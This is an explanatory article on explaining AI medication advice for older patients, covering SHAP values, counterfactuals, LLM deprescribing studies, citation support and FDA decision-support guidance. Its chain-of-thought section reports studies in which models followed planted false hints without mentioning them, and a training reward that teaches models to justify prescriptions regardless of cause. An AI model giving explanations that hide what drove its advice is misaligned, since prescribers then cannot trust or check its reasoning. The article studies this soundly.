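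Patients at high risk are not necessarily the most likely to benefit from a change in medication. Abuzour, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI-Assisted Tool That Identifies Patients With Multimorbidity and Complex Polypharmacy*, point out that very old age and frailty can put someone at the top of a risk list, although a medication review can't alter either. A patient further down may have a drug interaction that a pharmacist could fix the same day. Chen and Tao therefore want clinicians to treat a model's output as information, not as prescribing advice. To turn that output into a recommendation, a rule or a person must identify which medicine to change and what to do instead.

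### Shapley values and the resident's sleeping pill

A more detailed model could include falls and individual drugs. Suppose such a model gave the following predictions for four residents who are otherwise alike. The figures are invented. A "hypnotic" is a sleeping pill such as zolpidem.

| | No hypnotic | Hypnotic |
|---|---|---|
| **No falls** | 10% | 14% |
| **Falls** | 16% | 26% |

The resident in the constructed example has both factors, so her predicted risk is 26%, 16 percentage points higher than for a resident with neither. Falls alone add 6 points and the hypnotic alone adds 4. The remaining 6 points appear only when the two occur together, and there is no obvious way to divide them between the factors.

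SHAP divides them with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

- If falls come first, they add 6 points (10 to 16) and the hypnotic then adds 10 (16 to 26).
- If the hypnotic comes first, it adds 4 points (10 to 14) and falls then add 12 (14 to 26).

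Falls receive (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points and the hypnotic receives (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Together they account for exactly 16. For any number of inputs n, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have been added, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. A model with 14 inputs has 16,384 sets to evaluate, so the software uses mathematical shortcuts or estimates the result from a sample.

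Without the hypnotic, the model predicts a risk of 16% for this resident, not the 19% a prescriber might reasonably infer from "hypnotic: +7 points". Removing the hypnotic but keeping the falls lowers the predicted risk by 10 points, because it removes the whole effect of the combination. The 7 is an average over the two orders in which the hypnotic and the falls can be added, and one of them adds the hypnotic for a resident who has never fallen.

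Neither 7 nor 10 is the causal effect of stopping the drug. People who take sleeping pills sleep worse than people who don't and may get up more often at night, so some of them would fall even without the pill. To that extent, 10 points is too high. It could also be too low, because if zolpidem caused the resident's earlier falls, the model counts some of the drug's harm under "falls". Comparing users with non-users is also a poor guide to what happens when someone stops after four years, since the first weeks without the drug may bring withdrawal symptoms and worse sleep.

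Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, make the general point that these techniques describe how a model behaves. The techniques provide evidence about a treatment's effect only if the model itself is causal. To estimate the effect of stopping zolpidem, researchers need a randomised trial, or a careful imitation of one that uses records to compare patients who stopped with similar patients who continued. DynAIRx, the British project that includes Abuzour and colleagues' study, plans such an imitation as a component separate from its risk model.

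The points also depend on the starting point. The worked case measures from a resident with neither factor, but SHAP measures from the average prediction, as *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes it. If the reference group had equal numbers of residents in each of the four cells, the average would be 16.5%, and the same method would give falls 5.25 points and the hypnotic 4.25. In a home where every resident in the reference group took a hypnotic, the drug would receive no points, because it would not distinguish her from anyone else. Showing a prescriber that result would be dangerous, since this is the sort of home that overuses sleeping pills. A display of SHAP values should therefore state which group it uses for comparison.

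### Counterfactuals, similar patients and scoring systems

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that describes the smallest change to the input that would reverse the prediction. Its example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Suppose the nursing home's software flags residents at a risk of 20% or more. Without the hypnotic, the resident's predicted risk would be 16%, so the software could report that it would not have flagged her if she were not taking the drug. Because this result comes from running the model again with one input changed, it is closer to the prescriber's problem than a share of 7 points.

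Counterfactual explanations have their own problems, though. The resident would also have escaped the flag without her falls, at 14%, but nobody can undo a fall, so a designer has to specify which inputs the software may change. If the home lowered the threshold to 15%, stopping the hypnotic would no longer remove the flag, although neither the resident nor the model had changed. For a model with the Daegu inputs, the counterfactual might be "three fewer medicines", without identifying which three. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ from person to person. Tapering a sleeping pill may be easy for one resident and miserable for another, and the record may not distinguish between them. Like SHAP, a counterfactual describes a change in the prediction, which may not match what would happen to the patient.

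Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the current one. *Explainable AI*, an article on radiology, compares this to a radiologist's use of earlier cases. The software measures how far the resident's inputs are from those of past patients and retrieves the nearest cases, so the prescriber can see what happened to people with similar records.

This is less informative than it looks because the numbers are small. Even if the true risk is 26%, a set of ten such patients will contain one event or none about 22% of the time. The patients are also matched only on the recorded inputs. Ten women might match the resident on age, falls and zolpidem but take duloxetine for depression instead of nerve pain. If those who stopped zolpidem did well, the reason may be that their doctors stopped it only in healthier patients. Unless the model works by comparing cases, the examples on the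 screen may have had no special influence on its prediction.

A scoring system is a model that people can read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. It has a few inputs, each worth a whole number of points, and the user adds up the points and looks up the risk. Rudin notes that doctors have developed hundreds of them. Algorithms can now learn the points from data by finding the model with the lowest value of

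share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

If λ is 0.01, an extra term is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The scoring points are the model's actual calculation, so showing them is as faithful as showing a rule trace.

Simple addition can miss combinations, however. A logistic regression without a combined term that reproduced the 10%, 16% and 14% in the invented table would predict about 22% for a resident with both factors, instead of the table's 26%. The designer could add a term for the pair, but would have to think of it or have an algorithm search for it. A readable score is also easy to misread as a list of causes. "Hypnotic: 2 points" is no more causal than the SHAP value, so it doesn't show what stopping the pill would achieve.

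### The dispute over explaining opaque models

Post hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks they are the wrong solution for high-stakes decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Many post hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, the user can't tell which one case in ten it gets wrong. It can also match the original's output while using different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate it well by using race, and race would then appear as the reason for a prediction that never used it.

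This objection applies less well to Shapley values. In the worked case, the 9 and the 7 come from the model's own predictions and add up correctly. Rudin also objects that an explanation can leave out too much to be useful, and that fits Shapley values better. A prescriber who knows only the starting 10%, the 9 and the 7 cannot work out that the model predicts 16% without the hypnotic.

Rudin's other main claim is that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as diagnoses and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from understanding the model and correcting the data. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate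 interpretable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require developers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

The Daegu study supports her argument. Its logistic regression matched the random forest on AUROC, and the researchers then applied SHAP to the random forest. They argue that tree-based models can capture interactions that nobody specified in advance, and that SHAP lets clinicians see each patient's risk factors. Capturing interactions is an advantage in principle, but here it did not measurably improve discrimination. A model with hundreds of individual drugs as inputs might gain more. The DynAIRx researchers plan to compare logistic regression with a neural network that accounts for the order and timing of clinical events. They expect the network to predict better but to be difficult to explain and to install in general practice systems.

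Rudin also argues that doctors and judges often know things that the database lacks, and that they can't tell how much to adjust an opaque score to account for that knowledge. A prescriber reading the Daegu logistic regression could see that it leaves out falls and could adjust for the resident's two falls. However, a list of inputs would reveal the same omission in a random forest and takes almost no effort to provide.

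Ghassemi and colleagues, whose 2021 critique Cinà and colleagues summarise, accept that explanations can help to describe a model in general but deny that they can reassure anyone about a single patient. The user often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. When a heat map highlights part of a scan, nobody knows whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. The inputs in a health record, such as body mass index and glucose, have clear meanings, so a doctor can consider whether it makes sense for them to matter.

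This reply is only partly convincing. An explanation such as "Falls: +9 points" is clear, but it would look just as sensible if the resident's true risk were 5%. Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, but they acknowledge a study in which such methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

Explanations seem better at exposing mistakes than at confirming that an output is right. If the display listed the resident's creatinine as 0.90 and showed that it had added nothing to her score, a prescriber who had seen this week's 1.24 would know at once that the model had used the old result. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar case, in which clinicians distrust a prediction because the explanation presents laboratory results that worry them as no problem. The researchers want users to report such cases because one odd explanation may reveal a fault that affects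 many patients.

The strongest case for post hoc explanation is in auditing. Developers can use it to discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial, or to look for bias against a group of patients. Rudin herself cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the problem. But Hatherley and colleagues cite research suggesting that post hoc methods may not reveal misleading correlations that nobody already suspects.

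Hatherley and colleagues argue that an imperfect explanation can still help a clinician predict how a model's output will change when its inputs do. They point out that human experts also give reasons that don't reproduce how they reached a judgement, and that medicine relies on those reasons anyway. Unlike a model's explanation, though, a consultant can answer a follow-up question about a resident's sleep. Only experiments with clinicians can settle whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

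The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cinà and colleagues also advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible. The disagreement is about cases where the opaque model predicts clearly better, and in the Daegu study it did not.

### What general practice teams asked for

Abuzour and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 26 professionals and 13 patients in the United Kingdom between November 2022 and November 2023. The professionals included general practitioners, pharmacists, hospital specialists and a policy maker. The researchers asked what a tool should do to support structured medication reviews, in which a clinician goes through all of a patient's medicines with the patient. The tool did not yet exist. Some of the professionals probably had a particular interest in such technology, and the patients described themselves as not digitally engaged.

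They wanted to know why and how the tool had picked out a patient for review. The policy maker hoped it could also identify the circumstances in which patients tend to fall, so that those circumstances would trigger a review in future. Feature attribution could help with both, provided nobody mistook the predictors for causes.

Most of the other requests concerned facts in the record. Participants wanted a timeline of when each medicine was started, increased or stopped, next to diagnoses and recent blood results. One pharmacist spends much of the day calculating creatinine clearance by hand. Another participant said the most important thing missing was the reason for each prescription, since it is almost impossible to stop a drug without knowing why someone started it. SHAP values cannot supply that reason, and for the resident, a note reading "duloxetine: nerve pain" would probably help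 the review more than a ranking of 14 risk factors.

Participants also did not want frequent pop-ups, and the policy maker warned that practices would not switch on a tool that identified more patients than they had appointments for. Some doubted that the risk predictions would be accurate, and one pharmacist said that clinicians would ask for a published study or trial showing that the tool improved outcomes. Another pharmacist wanted to copy a summary or screenshot from the tool into the patient's notes, so that there would be a record of what it had shown that day if anyone later questioned a decision.

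## Recommendations and reasons written by language models

The reason for a prescription is often in a free-text note, which most rule engines cannot use and the Daegu risk model did not include. A large language model can process such a note. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers by predicting one piece at a time. Given a resident's record, it can produce a paragraph of advice with reasons and references. Unlike a rule trace, these reasons are also predicted text and don't record a calculation, so someone has to check them separately.

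### From the record to a draft

A language-model medication review usually goes roughly like this:

1. Software converts the patient's record into text, often in date order.
2. It searches guidelines or other documents for passages that bear on the patient, a step known as retrieval.
3. It combines the patient's details, the retrieved passages and an instruction into one prompt.
4. The model writes its advice, with reasons and, if the prompt asks for them, citations.

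A language model's recommendations depend a lot on the information it is given. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave their model coded diagnoses, results and prescriptions from English health records, but no free-text notes, because the data export didn't include any. They also didn't use retrieval, so the model had to rely on its training for medical knowledge.

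For retrieval, many systems turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They do the same with the patient's details and pick the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

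*Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prescribing tool that works this way but retrieves records of similar past patients instead of guidelines. In the paper's example, the tool is given a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and back pain, finds two similar men who were advised to take acetaminophen (paracetamol), and recommends the same dose for him. It is useful that a prescriber can look up the earlier cases, but they are a poor guide when the usual practice is itself the problem. In a nursing home that has renewed sleeping pills for years, the residents most like the one in the constructed example would probably be on zolpidem too.

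Retrieving guidelines avoids that problem, but there is little evidence that it improves advice for older people. Abedi, Chu and Khan (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Evidence-Informed Guidance on Cannabidiol Use*, tested six models on 64 simulated older adults and found that retrieval made the advice more cautious. However, they used only automated methods to evaluate the answers, and cautious advice is not always correct.

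### Three checks on the zolpidem advice

Suppose a model writes the following about the resident. The text is invented.

> Taper zolpidem. The resident has fallen twice at night in the past three months. The Beers Criteria advise against zolpidem in people with a history of falls and recommend cutting the dose by a quarter every two weeks.

A link after the last sentence opens the Beers criterion on falls.

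One check is whether the facts about the patient are right. The record contains two falls in three months but doesn't give the time of day, so "at night" is made up. This error is harmful because a fall at night is much stronger evidence that the sleeping pill was the cause than a fall after lunch. Anyone with the record open can find it, but finding a fall that nobody recorded is harder and requires asking the nurses.

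Another check is whether the cited source supports the sentence. The criterion advises against zolpidem after falls, but it contains no schedule for reducing the dose. A prescriber who only checked that the source mentions zolpidem would miss this. In *Evaluating Generative AI for Deprescribing*, Pavon, McDermott and colleagues (2025) think these models could write tapering schedules, among other things, for US veterans' hospitals, which are short of geriatricians and pharmacists. They want errors, omissions and made-up content assessed first.

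The remaining check is whether the stated reasons determined the advice. Comparing the draft with the record and the guideline can't show this, so someone has to delete the falls from the record and run the model again. If it still recommends a taper, the falls were not necessary for the advice. That wouldn't make the advice wrong, since the Beers Criteria advise against zolpidem for older people in general, and four years is far too long to take a short-term drug. But if the prescriber learns that the resident tripped over a loose rug both times, she needs to know whether the recommendation still stands, and the draft suggests that it doesn't.

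### How often the advice is right

Normand and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, on the records of 277 adults of all ages. An experienced clinician judged that 206 of the adults had a prescribing problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206, as well as 12 of the other 71.

Despite those strong figures, the model named every problem correctly and proposed the right remedy in only 71 of the 206 patients, about one in three. (The paper's figure of 46.9% fully correct includes 59 patients for whom the model rightly recommended no change.) In 57 patients it listed both real and mistaken problems, and in another 28 it listed only real ones but missed something.

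The researchers identified 178 failures, of which only 25 were factual errors. The worst of these errors concerned Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. The model's output implied in one case that the drug contained clopidogrel, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid. A reader who didn't know the brand could have believed any of these claims.

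The other 153 failures were errors of context. An 80-year-old woman with frailty, heart failure and kidney disease had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all four. For a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment, it correctly flagged amitriptyline as a problem but recommended stopping it at once instead of tapering it. It made the same kind of mistake in four patients, which is a reason to doubt its advice on zolpidem.

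Normand and colleagues classed about 92% of the failures as likely to cause no harm or only mild harm if a prescriber followed the advice without reviewing it. They thought one failure could cause severe harm. In that case, the advice was to stop verapamil immediately, which did not take into account that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate.

The perfect detection rate is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's output while judging each case and could more easily overlook problems it left out. The researchers tried to measure this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. From figures like this, they calculated that the model would repeat its first result in 87.8% of cases, whereas the clinician had agreed with that result in 95.7%. They attribute at least that difference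 to the influence of the output.

The average score also fell from 0.83 for patients taking four or fewer medicines to 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Nursing-home residents tend to be closer to the second group.

Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, studied the right age group but tested an old model, GPT-4o, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 92 patients had come to a US emergency department and took 626 oral medicines between them. The model first matched each medicine to criteria from Beers, STOPP and a list for emergency departments. It then used the test results, diagnoses and latest notes to decide whether each criterion applied to the patient. Two medical students did the same work, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements.

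GPT-4o was better than the students at matching medicines to criteria, but only 47% of its recommendations to deprescribe were correct, and it missed 24% of the medicines it should have identified. It recommended deprescribing 11.6% of the medicines, while the students recommended deprescribing 1.9%. In one case it recommended stopping an antidepressant because of a possible heart-rhythm problem, although the record contained no electrocardiogram. It also suggested stopping an anticoagulant in someone with a recent clot. The physicians reviewed only disagreements between the model and the students, so any mistake made by both would have counted as correct.

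The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o's confidence could be used to flag wrong recommendations. They sampled its answer five times and combined the answers with the confidence it gave for each. The resulting figure never fell below 54%, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a prescriber who saw "90% confident" next to the zolpidem advice would have learned very little about whether it was right.

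Narrower tasks seem easier. Michaels, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *RxReduce*, built a proof of concept that reads diagnoses and notes and advises only on proton pump inhibitors, a class of drugs that reduce stomach acid. It reached an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision (the share of recommendations that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

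GPT-4o's deprescribing recommendations scored 0.58 on the same measure, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

All these scores depend on someone's idea of the right answer. Normand and colleagues first looked for it in the records. Doctors changed medicines within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none, so the codes were useless as an answer key. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, avoided this difficulty by using 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, which come with official answers, unlike the case of a resident with falls, nerve pain and an incomplete record.

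### Whether the citations support the advice

In the best recent test of citations, *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 synthetic questions to fourteen models. The questions were based on four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the same guideline sections and had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotation was in the section. A language model, which the researchers had validated against human judgements, then decided whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

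| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Invented quotations were rare except in a few small models. The most common fault was a quotation that supported only part of the sentence it was attached to. In the zolpidem draft, for example, the quoted criterion covers the falls but not the taper. A long sentence with several details fails if the quotation leaves out any one of them, though Zhang and colleagues found that sentence length explains only part of the gap.

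For the last column, they searched the same guideline sections for quotations that would support the remaining claims. Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of its claims had support in the material, though often not in the words it quoted. This is reassuring about the claims, but a prescriber with two minutes to spare would still have to find the right passage herself.

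These were favourable conditions, because the models were given sections chosen to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit, SourceCheckup, in which models chose their own web sources for medical questions and at least half of the responses lacked full support from those sources. *MedCite* (2025) grades support as full, partial or none, which is more informative than counting any relevant link as a success.

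A fully supported sentence can still be wrong for a resident, for example one in hospice care, where the Beers Criteria do not apply.

### Whether the reasons determined the advice

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. Finding out whether this text shows how the model reached its answer requires an experiment, because a false account can read just as well as a true one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore recommends testing faithfulness in a separate study that changes the inputs, instead of having someone score it by reading the output.

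Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran three such experiments with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one, the models had to quote the words in the question that each reasoning step relied on. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

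This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor could also reach it without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time misses the combined effect of several. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the eight questions it originally got wrong. Average accuracy across all the questions fell by one to five percentage points, so the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected.

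The researchers also gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, but this had little effect on the answers, so there was little influence to mention in the explanations. Adding a false hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong, gave a clearer result. The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so in about half of the cases. The software used to find these mentions may have missed subtle ones, but its results matched human judgments on the sample that people checked.

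The nursing-home equivalent would be a line in the notes such as "Dr Smith wants the zolpidem continued." A hospital or supplier could run the resident's record through the model with and without that line. If the line changed the advice from "taper" to "continue" and the explanation mentioned only her insomnia, the prescriber would mistake Dr Smith's opinion for an independent assessment. The test needs several runs of each version, because the output can change even when the record doesn't.

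Researchers disagree about how to score such tests. They usually keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and give 1 if the reasoning mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This argument has some merit, since any written account leaves things out and the steps it does contain may still have affected the answer. But if a fact reversed the advice, a prescriber needs to see it in the explanation.

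Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in exam questions by reversing a severity ("acute" to "chronic"), negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the new detail appeared in a model's reasoning and whether the answer changed. In 72.9% of the edits, neither happened. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still produced reasoning about the acute form.

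Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were mostly right to keep their answers. The only evidence of unfaithfulness here is that the reasoning didn't mention the edit. That omission is strong evidence in the mountain sickness example, but a careful doctor might also not mention an edit that changed the sex of a patient with a broken wrist. The 72.9% figure therefore probably overstates the problem. Xu and colleagues could also examine the reasoning of only small models, and had only the answers from the three commercial models. Their other results still suggest unfaithfulness, because accuracy did not fall when the reasoning was corrupted or when the models were asked to answer without reasoning.

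All of these experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which deletes text from clinical cases and records whether the answer changes, describes its score as a test of sensitivity, not an account of the model's internal mechanism. For the zolpidem advice, sensitivity is most of what a prescriber wants to know. She could ask the supplier what happens to the recommendation if the falls are removed from the input, or if the duration is changed from four years to four nights.

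Some systems learn their reasons in a way that makes faithfulness unlikely to begin with. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MediRec*, started with hospital records and the medicines that doctors had prescribed at discharge. A large model then wrote a rationale for each prescription, and a smaller model learned to imitate the results. Further training rewarded the smaller model according to this formula:

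R = (1.5 × F1 + 1.5 × Jaccard + format) / 4

F1 and the Jaccard coefficient measure how well the model's list of medicines matches the doctors' list, and the format score checks that the reasoning has the required four parts. The formula does not measure whether the reasoning led to the list. Li and colleagues present the system as inherently explainable, but a model trained this way learns to justify whatever doctors usually prescribe. For example, the large model would have written a good reason for zolpidem if the resident had left hospital with it.

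### Tying the text to rules

Another approach is to let written rules decide and use software only to put the result into words. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called ATLAS. Its knowledge graph links medicines to conditions, risks, monitoring and alternatives, with the guideline evidence for each link. For each patient, ATLAS removes the links that don't apply and marks those that depend on missing information as unresolved. It then applies a fixed table of rules, starting with medicines to avoid, followed by cautions and then recommendations.

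Wang and colleagues used language-model agents to help develop the rules, but ATLAS calls no external language model when it produces advice for a patient. It builds its explanations from templates attached to the graph, so they resemble rule traces more than a chatbot's reasoning. If the resident's creatinine were missing, ATLAS would treat her kidney function as unknown and could prompt the user for the result.

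ATLAS got every part of the decision right in 92.0% of 201 constructed cases based on Beers, STOPP/START and similar sources, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 34.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for GPT-5. The three commercial models identified 98% to 99% of the medicines to avoid and made most of their errors on other parts of the decision. GPT-5, for example, did badly on cautions and alternatives.

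ATLAS had a large advantage, though, because its graph contained structured guideline knowledge and the reference answers also came from guidelines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of this access from that of the rest of the design. ATLAS's lead over Gemini shrank to 1.5 percentage points on 612 simpler cases involving a single disease and a fixed set of candidate medicines.

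In a harder test, some of the safety facts were hidden in 76 cases, and the systems could ask up to three questions. This is closer to the position of an off-site prescriber. No system did well. ATLAS got 23.7% of the cases completely right, compared with 7.9% for the best competitor. Its decisions were consistent with its evidence trail in 85.5% of the cases, so even a rule-based design did not guarantee a correct explanation.

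Three clinicians also compared ATLAS with Gemini on 40 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred ATLAS in 28 and Gemini in five, with seven ties. A majority of the clinicians flagged potentially unsafe advice in one ATLAS case and two Gemini cases. The automated evaluator had found no unsafe ATLAS recommendations in either of the test sets these cases came from, which is a good reason not to rely on automated judges alone.

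A hybrid system could instead use a language model to read notes and word the advice, with a rule engine between those two steps. For the resident, the model might find an old note that duloxetine was for nerve pain and show the prescriber the original sentence. The engine would then apply the Beers rules, and the model would write the result as a readable paragraph. But if the model misread a note, the engine would apply the rules to a false fact, and the model could still add an unsupported detail, such as "at night", to the final wording.

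Rules and reference databases would also not prevent many of the failures in the British test. A drug database would have corrected the errors about Monomil XL, and a rule could require a taper for amitriptyline or zolpidem. But the 80-year-old woman's case depended on the goals of her care, which were not in the record the model received.

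## What regulators expect to be shown with a recommendation

In the United States, medication advice software can fall outside medical device regulation if it lets prescribers check the basis of its recommendations. The European Union treats most such software as a medical device however clear its explanations are, and adds transparency duties if the software counts as AI. The United Kingdom still relies on older device rules that contain nothing specific about explaining recommendations.

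### Staying outside device regulation in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it reads the exemption in a guidance document of January 29, 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

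- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

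Most medication alerts meet the two conditions about data. The FDA counts laboratory results in the record, such as the resident's creatinine, as medical information. Software becomes a device if it analyses a "pattern" of repeated measurements, by which the FDA means streaming or closely spaced readings. The FDA treats hourly oxygen readings as a pattern, but its non-device examples include software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry. Two creatinine results eight months apart should therefore not count as a pattern. Software that analysed continuous readings from a medical bed sensor for signs of over-sedation would probably be a device.

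Several of the FDA's non-device examples are ordinary medication alerts. One warns that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta-blockers, and another flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A warning about zolpidem after falls is a similar rule. All of these examples must still meet the condition on independent review.

The FDA does not review software that falls outside the device definition. A developer can ask the agency to rule on whether its software is a device but does not have to, so the company that wrote an explanation is usually the first to judge whether it is good enough. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can return a software function to device regulation, after notice and comment, if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

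The four conditions are set by law, but the FDA's guidance on interpreting them does not bind the agency or the public. The word "should" in the guidance marks a recommendation, and a supplier may make independent review possible in another way. Leaving out one of the items below is therefore not an offence in itself, but a supplier that does so would need to be able to explain, if the FDA asked, how a prescriber can check the advice.

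### The FDA's items, one by one

**Intended user and population.** The software or its labelling (the documentation supplied with it) should state the software's purpose, which professionals it is for and which patients it covers. For the resident's system, the users could be prescribers and pharmacists in nursing homes, and the patients could be residents aged 65 or over who are not in hospice care. A prescriber could then tell if a home had bought a rule set written for hospital wards.

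**Required inputs and their quality.** The supplier should identify the medical information that the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be. The kidney rule for duloxetine, for example, needs age, sex, weight and creatinine. The FDA sets no maximum age for a blood result, so a supplier could accept results up to a year old, as the Edmonton system did, but disclosing this limit lets a prescriber disagree with it. In one of the FDA's examples, which uses a patient's daily step count, the software also shows the date of the measurement.

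The FDA wants a summary of the general method behind a recommendation, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, in enough detail for the intended user. For Beers alerts, the method is an expert panel. The agency advises describing the basis for a recommendation in plain language, even when the software is complex or proprietary.

The description of the data should let the professional judge whether they represent her patients, for example by disease, sex, ethnicity and place of collection. It should also show whether the developers followed good practice, such as testing on data not used for development. A nursing-home prescriber, for instance, would want to know that the Daegu model was trained only on data from outpatients.

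**Validation.** The FDA says suppliers should describe the results of their clinical studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or varies widely. It sets no minimum standard for performance, so a supplier could meet this item by honestly reporting results as modest as those from Daegu. The disclosure protects patients only if someone reads the figures and can interpret them.

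**Patient-specific facts, with missing or unexpected values.** The FDA wants the software's output to include the facts about the patient, while intended use, inputs, method, data and validation can all go in the labelling. The output should include what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The FDA also thinks it helps if the professional can see how the software applied its logic to this patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, as a rule trace does.

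The 2026 edition adds that suppliers should avoid information overload by putting the facts that matter most to the decision first and making further detail available. Developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. At a town hall in March 2026, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that the agency has no specific recommendations on what such tests should look like (FDA transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The agency may ask for the evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies.

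### Explanations that pass and explanations that fail

The FDA's worked examples are more informative than its list. Two of them describe almost the same product, which ranks treatments by searching a database for clinical studies of patients like the one in the record. The version for cancer drugs is not considered a device, because it provides the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings from the drugs' approved labelling. The version for depression is considered a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies or considerations such as those warnings.

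That failure is relevant to the resident because duloxetine is an antidepressant. A list that ranked duloxetine first without its kidney warning would omit the fact most likely to change a prescriber's mind.

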